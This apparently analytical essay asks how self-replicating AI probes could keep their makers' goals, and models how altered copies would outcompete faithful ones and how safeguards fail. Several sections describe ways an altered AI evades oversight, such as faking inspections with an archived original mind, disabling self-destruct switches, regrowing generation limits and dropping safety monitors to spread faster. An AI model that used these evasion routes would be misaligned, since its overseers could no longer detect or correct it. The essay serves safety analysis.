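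GPT-4o mini's failures in the trading experiments give the auditorium comparison some support, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always returned to its real goal with an equally short instruction. The length of an instruction alone therefore doesn't determine whether a system will follow it, though 64 simulated quarters are a very weak test of a plan that lasts millions of years. Ellen also thinks that anyone who wants to release such machines should have to prove they are safe, which is hard to dispute for probes that nobody could call back.

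### Refusing to think about it

An institution that couldn't tell good arguments from corrupting ones could avoid both. Forethought notes that if an argument always made supervisors distrust the minds that heard it, the institution could design weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep everyone away from it. When a decision depended on a question it was avoiding, the institution could settle for a safe option that was worse than the best one. For example, if asking whether animals under a moon's ice can suffer might corrupt a probe, the probe could leave that moon alone and mine another.

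A more cautious institution could stop all unnecessary philosophical inquiry. Forethought points out that even an incoherent set of values might then last, because nobody would discover the incoherence. The most cautious institutions could also halt technological and social change, and so never face a situation their makers hadn't considered.

Halting everything could lead to extinction, since a civilisation that stopped too early might not leave its planet before it became uninhabitable. Probes would already have left, but they could hardly settle unfamiliar systems without learning. Halting only philosophy would reduce competence less, but the makers would lose any chance to find out that they had been wrong about happy lives. If careful reflection would lead every civilisation to similar values, as Forethought thinks possible, then only those that refused to reflect could keep very different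 ones.

Someone might eventually want to undo such a decision. Formation Research, which studies how bad arrangements could become permanent, proposes regular resets, or "enforced amnesia", to loosen an AI's hold on power. These resets are meant to let the world change around an AI that no longer fits it, whereas Forethought uses resets to preserve values. Formation Research also suggests adding random noise to an AI's weights, but admits that this would probably make the AI worse at everything. The resets would fail against a system that can rewrite its own design, as a probe probably could.

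### If the minds matter

Erasing ten years of a person's memories to keep them loyal would be terrible. Forethought accepts that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems with human minds, and that AI systems might also matter morally. To show how well testers could learn a mind's goals, it imagines thousands of conversations with copies of one human, some under great stress and some on drugs. It does not settle whether an institution built on such methods would be a moral catastrophe. It replies that very different minds may not be harmed by the same things, and that designers might be able to build minds that resets don't harm. It also wants to know what unscrupulous people could do with these methods.

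The scale makes the question hard to put off. If 10^11 probes each reset one mind every ten years, they would carry out 10^16 resets in a million years, not counting the judges woken for one case and then switched off. If these minds can be harmed, makers who sent out probes to create happy lives could harm more minds along the way than have ever lived on any planet.

A probe could archive each retired mind instead of deleting it. If each mind takes up a petabyte and a reset happens every ten years, the archive would grow by a tenth of an exabyte every 1,000 years. That is small beside a one-exabyte library at first, but the archive would outgrow the library after 10,000 years. The probe could wake these minds once settlement had ended and resources were no longer scarce. Some would have altered goals, so the probe would need a way to let them live without giving them control of the factory.

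## Working out whether copies that drop costly values would take over

Even careful makers should expect some altered copies, since nobody knows how to make changes through learning as rare as storage errors. A hundred altered probes among 10^11 would be a trivial loss if there were never more than a hundred. The worry is that they would multiply until they made up most of the fleet, which could happen if five things are true:

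1. Some copies end up with altered goals.
2. Some of the alterations remove a costly value, which is a goal that uses resources a copy could otherwise spend on making more copies.
3. Copies without the costly value multiply faster than faithful ones.
4. Their offspring inherit the alteration.
5. Nothing removes them.

The makers can prevent a takeover by making any one of these conditions false. For example, if every parent loads its offspring from the archive, a goal that changed during the parent's lifetime disappears when the parent wears out, unless the offspring pick it up from the parent's log. If dropping the value saves no resources, altered copies stay about as rare as the errors that produce them.

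### RNA that lost its genes in a test tube

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, showed how quickly a population can lose whatever doesn't help it copy itself. They studied Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. Inside a bacterium, the RNA needs genes for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. The researchers put the RNA in a test tube with the ready-made enzyme and plenty of raw material, so it no longer needed those genes.

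The researchers let the RNA copy itself for 20 minutes, moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. They shortened the copying time in stages to five minutes, so the molecules that finished first supplied most of each new sample.

After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the ninth, the researchers found no full-length RNA. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83 per cent of the original genome and were producing new molecules 15 times as fast. Their shorter length accounts for a factor of about six, and the enzyme also added nucleotides 2.6 times as fast.

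Later accounts disagree about the lengths. *Viruses and Evolution* gives a fall from 4,217 nucleotides (the units of RNA) to 218, a loss of 95 per cent. *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives 3,300 to 470 and credits a later paper. The 1967 paper contains no nucleotide counts, but the final mass it reports, about 170,000 daltons, works out at roughly 500 nucleotides. The figure of 218 probably belongs to a smaller molecule from later experiments.

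The ability to make a virus was like the happy lives in the probes' third order, because it took resources without helping with copying in the test tube. But the experiment rewarded only speed, and copies that lost the ability had a very large advantage. The enzyme also makes frequent mistakes, while a probe would copy its data almost perfectly.

*Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final RNA had lost all its genes but kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises. Selection preserves what copying requires, which is the reason for locking a probe's blueprints to its goal file. In a second experiment described in the review, Spiegelman's group added ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three small changes and resisted the chemical better. A designer who slows reproduction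 as a safeguard should therefore expect selection to favour any copy that escapes the restriction.

### Why accurate copying does not protect a slower original

In 1971 Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself for selection to preserve it. Suppose an original sequence of L symbols leaves σ copies for every one left by an altered sequence, and that each symbol has a probability u of being copied wrongly. The chance that a whole copy is correct is

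Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

The original leaves σQ correct copies of itself for every copy an altered sequence leaves. It holds its place only if σQ is greater than 1, which means that

L < ln σ / u

This limit is the error threshold. If the original sequence copies itself ten times as fast as the others and one symbol in 1,000 is miscopied, selection can preserve a sequence of up to about 2,300 symbols. A sequence of 1,000 symbols would settle at about 30 per cent of the population, while one of 5,000 would be displaced by its own faulty copies.

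A probe looks very safe by this measure. With 41 stored copies of each bit, u is about 2 × 10^-31. Since L is 10^18, rivals would not displace faithful copies even if the faithful copies multiplied only one part in a trillion faster.

But a faithful copy that keeps a costly value multiplies more slowly than copies that have dropped it. Eigen's result applies to what he called the master sequence, which *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* defines as the sequence with the highest replicative ability. If altered copies grow 1 per cent faster, σ is 1/1.01, its logarithm is negative, and no sequence is short enough to satisfy the formula. Even perfect copying doesn't help once an altered copy exists, because the altered copy multiplies fastest and accurate copying preserves its goals instead.

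*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* notes that the threshold's existence depends on how growth rates vary between sequences, and that most studies assume a single fast sequence surrounded by slower ones. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, give a simpler version that can be applied to a slower original. Each type has w offspring and loses a fraction μ of them to mutation, so it replaces itself at the rate

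w(1 − μ)

and the type with the higher rate wins. In one of their examples, the favoured type has three offspring to its rival's two, but loses twice as large a share of them. When it loses half and the rival loses a quarter, each leaves 1.5 unaltered offspring. If the mutation rate rises any further, the favoured type dies out.

Losses could help the makers if altered copies suffered more of them. An altered line with a 1 per cent growth advantage shrinks relative to the original line if 2 per cent of its offspring fail or regain their original goals, since 1.01 × 0.98 is about 0.99. *Cancer quasispecies and stem-like adaptive aneuploidy* sets out Eigen's fuller equation, which also subtracts a death rate. Removing altered copies raises their death rate, and to stop the altered line from increasing its share, the makers have to remove copies at least as fast as its growth advantage adds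 them.

### A two-part test

The makers can estimate the danger by asking how many altered lines to expect and how long one would need to take over.

The expected number of altered lines is N × p, where N is the total number of copies and p is the chance that a copying step produces a working probe that lacks the costly value and passes on the loss. Suppose that one step in a million changes a probe's goals, one such change in 1,000 removes only the third order, and offspring inherit a tenth of those losses. Then p is 10^-10, and 10^11 copies would produce about ten altered lines. For a 95 per cent chance of none, p must be below about one in two trillion. The error budget allows only 0.02 wrong bits in the whole fleet, so storage errors add very little to p, but the budget doesn't cover learning or building errors.

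Some altered lines will die out by chance while they are still small. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that, in a large population of constant size, a single mutant with a small advantage s survives with a probability of about 2s. With an advantage of 1 per cent, about one line in 50 would survive. A growing fleet loses fewer lines, because most probes leave at least one descendant.

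To find how long a takeover would last, the makers can use an equation from Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, which describes how the shares of competing groups change. If x is the share of altered copies and t counts generations, it becomes

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x)

The solution is that the ratio of altered to faithful copies multiplies by e^s in each generation. A single altered copy among N starts at a ratio of about 1/N, and altered copies make up half the fleet when the ratio reaches 1. This takes

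t = ln(N) / s

generations. For N = 10^11, ln(N) is 25.3.

| Growth advantage (s) | Generations until half the fleet is altered | Years, at 200 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 500,000 |
| 0.13% | 19,500 | 3.9 million |
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 50 million |
| One trillionth | 2.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^15 |

A line that crosses the galaxy in 20,000 generations is therefore in danger only if s is above about 0.13 per cent. If probes fly 50 light-years between stops and need only 2,000 generations, the threshold rises to about 1.3 per cent.

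Doubling s halves the time, but the starting number of altered copies makes much less difference. If s is 1 per cent, a fleet that starts with one altered copy reaches the halfway point after 2,530 generations, and a fleet that starts with 100 reaches it after 2,070. Reducing p is therefore most useful when it brings the expected number of altered lines well below one. If the makers can't do that, they gain more by reducing s.

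Altered copies would be rare for most of a takeover. With a 1 per cent replication advantage, they would make up about half a per cent of the fleet after 2,000 generations. Their share would later rise from 1 to 99 per cent in about 920 generations.

The value of s has to be an average over the whole journey. In one of Crawford's examples, ten groups take turns growing fastest, but a steadier group that is never the fastest eventually outnumbers them all. Similarly, an altered probe that copies itself 5 per cent faster at one stop in ten but 3 per cent slower at the other nine will lose out.

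An altered line that spreads could later be displaced by another. Crawford also models three groups that grow by factors of 1, 1.5 and 1.8 in each step. The middle group rises from 1 per cent of the population to just over 20 per cent, then its share falls as the fastest-growing group overtakes it. Probes that had lost only the third order could likewise be displaced by probes that had lost more of their orders.

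### Chance and distance at the frontier

The takeover formula assumes a well-mixed population, in which every probe competes with every other. Real probes would compete only with their neighbours, and only those at the frontier would send copies to the stars beyond. Whatever traits the frontier probes happened to have would spread with those copies, an effect biologists call gene surfing.

In 2007 Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues mixed two strains of gut bacteria that differed only in colour and let a drop of the mixture spread across a plate. The middle of the colony stayed mixed, but the growing edge split into sectors, each a single colour. Neither strain had an advantage, so chance decided which cells' descendants filled each sector.

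A standard formula gives the chance that one altered copy's descendants will take over a group of n probes, if they multiply r times as fast as the rest:

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^n)

Suppose ten frontier probes compete for the next few stars. An altered copy that multiplies 2 per cent more slowly has a 9.1 per cent chance of taking over, barely less than the 10 per cent with no disadvantage. In a group of 1,000, its chance would be about 3 in 100 billion. The designer therefore can't rely on selection to weed out slower copies at the frontier. A small advantage doesn't help much there either, since a copy that multiplies 1 per cent faster has a 10.5 per cent chance.

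Biologists call the buildup of harmful mutations at the edge of a spreading population expansion load. In 2017 Lars Bosshard and colleagues reported an experiment in which bacteria spread across plates for about 1,650 generations. Strains with a high mutation rate became less fit over time, while strains with a lower rate did not. High-mutation strains grown in a well-mixed container became fitter than their ancestor. This is another reason for probes to make few errors when building copies, because selection will not remove those errors at the frontier.

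A lasting advantage still counts at the frontier, but it has to be an advantage in speed. Building extra offspring is of little use if others have already settled every star within reach. Suppose home is at the centre of a flat, circular galaxy with a radius of 50,000 light-years, and an altered line starts at a distance r from home and advances 1 + s times as fast as the rest. Where altered and faithful territory meet, both frontiers move outwards together, so the altered line can use its extra speed only to spread sideways. By Pythagoras, the sideways speed is about √(2s) times the outward speed. By the time the frontier reaches the rim, the altered line has gained a share of about

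√(2s) × ln(50,000 / r) / π

| Speed advantage | Line starts 100 light-years from home | 1,000 light-years | 25,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.13% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |
| One trillionth | 0.0003% | 0.0002% | 0.00003% |

For a 1 per cent advantage, the well-mixed formula predicts that an altered line will take over almost completely within 3,000 generations, but on a spreading frontier even an early altered line gets only about a quarter of the rim. For a 0.01 per cent advantage, the formula predicts no danger, but an early line on the frontier still gets 3 per cent of the rim. An altered line with no advantage would also keep the wedge of territory in front of it, which is about 0.8 per cent of the rim if the line starts 100 light-years from home.

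The timing of an alteration therefore matters a lot. In this flat galaxy, if stars are 5 light-years apart, only about 1,300 systems lie within 100 light-years of home. Checking the probes in those systems much more thoroughly than the rest would take little extra effort and would protect the ancestors of the whole fleet.

### What a faithful copy gives up

If a probe puts off all spending on happy lives until settlement has ended, as Shulman proposed, it only has to carry the extra instructions for that goal while it spreads. Since data storage would be a small part of a probe's mass, he estimated that this might slow travel by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the probes with this goal, his Eudaimonians, would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, which lack it.

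In a universe with unlimited room, even that delay would eventually matter, because the faster line could keep pulling ahead forever. Shulman replied that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so probes can only ever get to those within a few billion light-years. The galaxy is also too small for such a tiny advantage to matter, since the takeover table shows that an advantage of a trillionth would need 2.5 × 10^13 generations, and crossing the galaxy takes 20,000.

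A reasonable guess is that carrying the instructions slows a copy's growth by a trillionth, but protecting them slows it much more. Suppose an altered copy takes 200 years per generation, half of it flying and half building. The table shows how much longer a faithful copy might take, and treats the extra time as the altered copy's growth advantage. This is roughly right for probes that build two or three offspring each, but for large advantages the formula needs ln(1 + s) in place of s.

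| What only the faithful copy does | Extra time per generation | Growth advantage of dropping it | Generations until half the fleet is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the text of the third order | About 0.1 seconds × 0.06 | One trillionth | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| Spends 17 hours checking hashes | 17 hours | 0.001% | 2.6 million |
| Spends 1% of its building capacity on happy lives | 1 year | 0.5% | 5,000 |
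| Resets its mind every ten years and spends a year relearning | 11 years | 5.6% | 470 |
| Spends half its building capacity on happy lives | 100 years | 50% | 60 |

The text of the third order adds only about six thousandths of a second to each generation of a faithful copy, so dropping it saves almost no time. Dropping the resets saves more than 50 billion times as much. An altered copy could therefore spread because it had lost this safeguard, even with the third order intact in its memory, and its goals could then drift without correction.

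Some safeguards give copies a net advantage in reproducing. The hash check also catches damaged blueprints, and if it saves one offspring in 1,000 from failing, a copy that skips it gains 0.001 per cent but loses 0.1 per cent of its offspring. Careful manufacturing also gives an advantage, though it takes longer to appear. Kowald's fast, imprecise probes get ahead at first but wear out after 225 light-years. A safeguard that protects only the third order never helps a copy reproduce enough to offset its burden, so the makers should build it into a safeguard that does.

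### Whether selection favours selfish goals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, generalised the case for deferring costly values in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). If one planner wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself, both have reason to gather resources first. He argued that evolution on Earth looks selfish partly because animals don't plan far ahead, so they gather resources only if they have an immediate drive to. Parents also can't copy their values into their children, and a charitable foundation's values drift towards those of the people it hires.

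Machines that planned ahead and copied their values exactly would have neither problem. Christiano concluded that selection would then favour patience, since those who care most about the distant future would do most to shape it. A faithful copy of a probe would therefore lose ground if it started creating happy lives too early, but wanting to create them would not itself be a disadvantage.

One commenter replied that the value-stable planners people can build in time may be too inefficient to compete with other designs, although they might survive without competitors. Christiano thought a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. He put the chance of handling the transition well between 50 and 90 per cent.

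Resets support the commenter's point because they use resources to keep a goal stable rather than to pursue it. But a probe fleet starts with no competitors, because one civilisation builds the whole line. Any rivals would have to be altered copies or come from another civilisation, and the fleet's makers have some control over how often altered copies arise.

Crawford raises the separate problem that patient people can have terrible values. A fanatic may care as much about the distant future as an altruist does. Patience therefore doesn't protect the makers' goals from an equally patient altered copy that wants to cover the galaxy with efficient factories. Such a copy has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage relative to a faithful one, so its share depends on how often and how early such alterations arise.

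Crawford also argues that people who care about the long term may act more cautiously because they worry about irreversible mistakes. Caution could also slow probes. Suppose a probe refuses to dismantle a moon with animals under its ice, and finding other material takes an extra 100 years. If one system in 1,000 has such a moon, the average delay is 0.1 years per generation, or 0.05 per cent of a generation's length, and the descendants of a copy without this scruple would need about 50,000 generations to make up half the fleet. If one system in 100 has such a moon, the delay is 0.5 per cent and they would need about 5,000 generations.

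In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will tend to produce selfish AI systems. By the biologist Richard Lewontin's criteria, selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions as companies and armies customise them, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the less constrained AI will tend to win customers.

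Hendrycks's argument and Christiano's are compatible because they concern different sacrifices. An AI company that obeys the law loses business today, while a probe that plans to create happy lives in four million years gives up almost nothing until then. The variation in Hendrycks's argument also comes mainly from many developers who want different things, so a line of exact copies from a single maker would vary much less. He accepts that the strength of selection is an open question, and s is a way to measure it.

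Software could copy itself far faster than probes could. Suppose a billion copies of an AI program each make new copies every ten minutes, and one altered copy has a 1 per cent advantage. Its descendants would make up half the population after about 2,070 generations, which is about two weeks. If every faithful copy used 5 per cent of its computing power on a safety monitor and the altered copy did not, its descendants would reach half the population in about three days. Nobody has seen AI programs spread like this, and the calculation assumes that they compete freely for computers and that nobody shuts the altered ones down.

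### When the spending starts

Deferring the third order keeps s tiny only until a probe begins to carry it out. If a probe devotes half its building capacity to happy lives while there are still empty stars nearby, altered copies gain a 50 per cent advantage. If its neighbours have already settled every star within reach, using that capacity for happy lives doesn't reduce the new territory it can settle.

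A system deep inside settled territory might still help the frontier, for instance by designing better engines and sending the plans ahead. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do this until it no longer produced noticeable gains. When that happens depends on the frontier's speed. If the frontier advances at a fortieth of the speed of light, messages catch up with it easily, so old systems can go on helping throughout the crossing. If it advances at 99 per cent of the speed of light, messages take so long to reach it that creating happy lives soon becomes the best use of most old systems.

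Selection for patience also has no obvious stopping point. If two lines disagree about whether settlement has ended, the line that waits longer settles any stars the other missed. The makers can reduce this pressure by giving every probe the same precise rule for when to stop waiting, such as a fixed date after the last reachable star should have been settled.

Settled systems also need defending, as the commenter on Shulman's post pointed out. If they are easy to capture, every system has to put its resources into weapons and never gets to use them for happy lives. Shulman replied that the distances between stars favour defenders. He accepted that the need for defence might rule out very slow plans, such as using a star's energy over trillions of years, but thought a system could at least use its resources quickly.

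How much a faithful system can safely use for its values depends on the size of the defender's advantage. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources, a system that uses half its output for happy lives and the other half for defence is safe unless five similar systems put everything into attacking it. If equal resources are enough, a single neighbour could conquer it. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for interstellar war.

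Machines also wear out, so copying continues after the galaxy is full. Suppose each system loses its probe once every million years, and altered neighbours are 10 per cent more likely to fill the vacancy because they devote no resources to happy lives. By the well-mixed formula, altered copies would make up half the fleet after about 250 rounds of replacement, or 250 million years. Each round also makes another 10^11 copies, which would add about ten new altered lines at the earlier rate. The makers could avoid both problems by having each system repair or replace its own machines from its own archive, which would leave no vacancies for neighbours to fill.

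## Finding and stopping altered copies across long distances

An altered probe may pass its checks before activation, or drift afterward, and end up running a factory around its own star, too far from home for anyone there to stop it. It might still shut itself down, reach a limit on its number of generations, fail an inspection by neighbouring probes, or meet a machine built to destroy it. Each of these safeguards uses some of a faithful copy's time or material, so a copy that loses one can grow faster than the faithful copies.

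### Self-destruction

When a human cell finds damage it can't repair, it may kill itself through a process called apoptosis. A probe could likewise test itself every day and erase its memory if it failed.

False alarms would destroy some faithful copies. Suppose the test wrongly fails a sound probe once in ten million tries. A probe that takes 200 years per generation runs the test about 73,000 times, so 0.7 per cent of faithful probes destroy themselves in each generation. Copies without the switch lose none this way, and their descendants would make up half the fleet after about 3,500 generations. The designers could almost eliminate false alarms by requiring three processors to agree before a probe destroys itself, but then one processor that always reports a pass would stop an altered probe from doing so.

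A worn circuit can disable the switch, or a probe with new goals can disable it on purpose. The test may also miss changes caused by learning, which leave the goal file undamaged. The designers could instead give control of the switch to an unused copy of the original mind, which would wake every century to review the probe's recent decisions. However, the copy would have to rely on the probe's own account of those decisions.

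### A limit on generations

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes limiting how many times a line of machines can reproduce, much as the Hayflick limit restricts most human cells to roughly 40 to 60 divisions. Each division shortens a human cell's telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of its chromosomes, and the cell stops dividing when they become too short. Ellery's replicator stores its instructions in magnetic cores, small rings that hold one bit each, with a tail of blank cells. Before it builds an offspring, it physically removes one cell from its tail, and the offspring receives the shortened version. Once the tail is gone, the line can't reproduce.

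If each machine builds two offspring per generation and keeps working, the population triples every generation. A tail of 13 cells allows 3^13 machines, or about 1.6 million, and an alteration in the tenth generation could spread to at most 27 of them. For the galaxy, Ellery suggests 24 generations, which he says would produce 424 billion machines, but his formula gives 282 billion. The larger figure seems to be the sum of every generation's population, which counts older machines repeatedly.

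Either number would be enough for every star, but if the machines stop every 5 light-years, 24 generations take them only 120 light-years from home, within a region of about 58,000 systems. Crossing the galaxy would require a tail of 20,000 cells, which would allow 3^20,000 machines, too many for the tail to be a useful limit.

A short limit that neighbours can renew would work better. Each probe might have a tail of ten cells, and need signatures from five of seven neighbouring probes to lengthen it. Ten generations take 2,000 years on Tipler's faster schedule and a request takes decades, so faithful copies that asked early would lose almost no time. If its neighbours refused, an altered line would end within 50 light-years, after reaching at most about 4,200 systems.

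Cancers get past the Hayflick limit by rebuilding their telomeres. The cells that produce eggs and sperm do this with an enzyme called telomerase, which most other cells switch off. Ellery reports that telomerase is active in 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours, and that the rest lengthen their telomeres by copying them from one another. An altered probe would have an easier task, since it makes memory cells in its own factory and could add any number of them to its offspring's tails.

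Ellery also points out that to give two offspring the same tail, the machine needs a second counter that stops it after two, and if that counter jams, the machine keeps building without limit. As a last safeguard, he would store a computer virus that activates when a machine starts a third offspring. The virus could set all the weights in the machine's neural networks to zero, but fine metal whiskers sometimes grow across gaps in circuits and might restore the connections. He therefore prefers a virus that replaces the weights with ones that can only output themselves. A faulty trigger would also replace a sound machine's weights, and an altered copy that builds exactly two offspring would never activate the virus.

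### Inspection by neighbours

Neighbouring probes could look for changes that a probe can't see in itself. Ellery and Eiben would remove their lunar machines' ability to transmit to each other, so that none could borrow another's computing power, but this would also prevent such checks. Barlow (2012) relies on communication between colonies in *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*. His colonies would be 10 to 100 light-years apart and would plan their exploration together by signal, since messages take little time compared with flights or building probes. They could use the same signals to inspect each other.

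A radio inspection is easy to fool, though. If a neighbour asks for a hash of the goal file, an altered probe can compute it from the intact file. If the neighbour describes a situation and asks what the probe would do, the probe can run an archived copy of the original mind and pass on its answer. A reliable inspector would have to visit the system and read the machine's memory directly. Wiley expects a probe with more than human intelligence to recognise when its offspring is severely abnormal, but a probe that has lost only its third order behaves normally until settlement ends.

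Because altered copies are so rare, most of the probes that fail an inspection could be faithful. At the rate assumed earlier, 10^11 copies produce about ten altered lines. If inspectors examine each probe once, when its line is new, and wrongly condemn one faithful probe in a million, they will condemn about 100,000 faithful probes along with the ten altered ones. If a second, independent inspector must agree before they act, the expected number of wrongly condemned probes falls to 0.1. But if one probe in ten million has found something, such as animals under a moon's ice, that makes its conduct look wrong to every inspector, second opinions wouldn't help, and 10,000 faithful probes would be destroyed.

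Inspection also gets weaker after an altered lineage has spread, because a probe deep inside its territory has mostly altered neighbours, and they would pass each other's inspections.

### Whether a hunter can arrive in time

If inspection exposes an altered probe, someone still has to stop it. By Kowald's figures, a probe takes 500 years to fly to the next star, 5 light-years away, and another 500 years to build its first copy. The table assumes that an altered probe can be detected as soon as it starts building, and that its nearest neighbour has a hunter ready to launch.

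| Event | Year, at 0.01 of the speed of light | Year, at half the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour hears | 5 | 5 |
| The hunter arrives | 505 | 15 |
| The altered probe launches its first copies | 500 | 500 |
| Those copies reach the next stars | 1,000 | 510 |

The slow hunter arrives five years after the copies have left. The fast one arrives 485 years before they leave, but only because building a copy still takes 500 years. If building took only ten years, the fast hunter would also arrive five years late. Whenever a flight takes as long as building a copy, the hunter is late by however long the warning took to travel.

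The neighbour can do better by sending hunters to the stars where the copies will go. If the stars formed a regular grid, the altered probe would have five nearest stars besides the neighbour, the farthest 10 light-years from the neighbour. A slow hunter launched in year 5 would reach that star in year 1005, five years after a copy landed and 495 years before that copy finished building. Six hunters could therefore contain the outbreak, even at a hundredth of the speed of light. But if the first visible sign was the launch in year 500, the hunter would reach the farthest star in year 1505, after the copy there had launched offspring.

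At the slower speed, a hunter must start from within 4.95 light-years to catch the original altered probe before it launches, so in practice each system needs its own guard. At half the speed of light, one post can protect everything within 167 light-years, or about 155,000 systems. Allowing for overlap, roughly a million posts could protect the galaxy if they detected each alteration immediately.

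A guard already stationed at the next star has plenty of time to prepare for slow copies. Even if the launch is the first sign, the guard learns of it 495 years before they arrive, though only five years before fast copies would. Guarding is harder at the frontier, where nobody has settled the next star yet. A guard there would have to travel with the probe it watches, and if the same parent built both, both might be altered. Guards also take time to build. If building one adds 250 years to Kowald's 1,000-year generation, an altered line that skips this work gains a 25 per cent advantage, and if the guards fail to stop it, it would make up half the fleet after about 113 generations.

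### Predators and prey

The faithful probes would have to build fewer hunters if the hunters could copy themselves and spread on their own. Researchers have modelled something similar while studying whether altered probes that prey on others could explain the absence of alien machines. They use equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s for predators and prey.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, lets R be the number of original probes around a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands:

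dR/dt = b·R·(1 − R/K) − d·R·P

dP/dt = e·R·P − m·P

Here b is the rate at which originals multiply, K is the largest number the system can support, d is the rate at which predators destroy them, e is the rate at which predators multiply by consuming originals, and m is the predators' death rate. Forgan adds terms for probes arriving from other stars and leaving for them. In one test he used a single star with b = 0.6, d = 1.333, e = m = 1 (with time in millions of years) and K = 20. The two populations rise and fall in turn, then settle. Setting both equations to zero gives R = m/e = 1 and P = 0.43, so about 1,000 originals survive out of a possible 20,000. If the originals multiplied faster, the final number of predators would rise but the number of originals would stay the same, because R doesn't depend on b.

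Forgan then linked 500 stars into a network and started with probes at only one of them. The totals settled when every star had the same conditions but kept fluctuating when growth rates, capacities or migration varied from star to star. Large numbers of originals survived in every case, and he concluded that predators can't explain why nobody has seen a probe. In his model, the stars don't move and never run out of raw material.

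The model also assumes that predators starve without prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider this unrealistic, since an altered probe can presumably still mine asteroids. In the same notation, their equations are

dR/dt = b·R − d·R·P − B·R

dP/dt = e·R·P − m·P + A·P + B·R

where A is the rate at which predators multiply using ordinary resources, and B is the rate at which originals turn into predators. With b = 1, d = 0.5, B = 0.01, m = 0.2 and A = 0.95, the originals decline whenever P is above 1.98. The predators keep growing even with nothing to hunt, because A is greater than m. They soon pass that level and never fall back, so the originals die out. The result is the same if B is zero and the alteration happens only once.

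In both models, altered predators fail to clear the galaxy of probes. The two results are much alike for someone searching for alien machines but opposite for the makers, because in Chen and colleagues' model the galaxy fills with probes and none of them is faithful.

Chen and colleagues treat all the probes as one well-mixed population, so faithful probes have nowhere to escape to. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, agree with Wiley that predators could hardly catch the originals on a real frontier. But Wiley adds that predators can block the territory behind the place where they arise, leaving a "shadow" that the originals never reach. If predators arose at enough places around home, they could enclose the originals completely. Wiley points out that other civilisations might still fill the gaps, but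 this would not help makers who want their own goals to spread.

The same equations apply to hunters sent against altered copies, except that the altered copies are now the prey. Hunters that live only on altered copies would never eliminate them, because the prey population in Forgan's equations settles at m/e instead of zero. Hunters that can also mine asteroids could eliminate them, but they would be another self-replicating line whose goals can drift. If one began to mistake faithful probes for altered ones, it would become the predator in Chen and colleagues' model.

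It would be safer for faithful probes to build hunters that can't reproduce. If altered probes triple in number every generation, the hunters have to destroy more than two-thirds of each generation for the line to shrink. If they destroyed 90 per cent, a line of 1,000 would be gone in about six generations. The hunters could destroy a much smaller fraction and still keep altered copies from increasing their share of a growing fleet, since they would only have to cancel the altered copies' growth advantage over faithful ones.

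Chen and colleagues also advise against a kill code that shuts down any probe that no longer recognises the originals as its own kind. They worry that this would tie recognition to foraging, so a single alteration might affect both and produce predators that eat only the originals. The two populations would then fluctuate or settle instead of growing exponentially. That is a bad outcome for a designer who wants as many probes as possible, but it is better than the alternative for makers who care about the third order, because some faithful probes survive when A is zero.

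### How bodies suppress cancer

Wiley found it reassuring that cancer is rare per cell division. Bodies keep it rare through several safeguards, including DNA repair, apoptosis, the Hayflick limit and immune cells that kill abnormal ones. These safeguards also harm healthy cells. The protein p53, for example, makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, which protects against cancer but, as Ellery notes, promotes ageing. Even with these defences, cancer causes around 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries.

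Larger species don't get more cancer, although they have more cells. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, and part of the explanation may be that large animals have stronger defences. Elephants have about 20 copies of the gene for p53, a protein that helps prevent tumours, while humans have one. A designer could similarly add more safeguards when planning a larger fleet.

But cancers can usually lose safeguards one at a time, because cells pass each loss on to their descendants. Losing DNA repair early makes later losses more likely, since cells without one kind of repair mutate 100 to 1,000 times as fast. Suppose a probe has three safeguards, and each fails once in a million copying steps. All three would fail together in one step in 10^18, which would almost certainly never happen in a fleet of 10^11. But if failures pass undetected to offspring, about 8 in every million probes 20,000 steps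 from home would have lost all three. Each parent would therefore have to test every safeguard in its offspring by triggering it in a simulation, and rebuild any that failed.

A deeper weakness of the comparison with cancer is that a fleet of probes isn't one of many competing fleets. Immune systems work as well as they do because animals with poor ones left fewer descendants, so selection among whole animals kept selection among their cells in check. Nothing similar favours fleets that are good at stopping altered copies, while selection inside the fleet favours copies that escape. The defence also has to stop every runaway line, since only one needs to escape.

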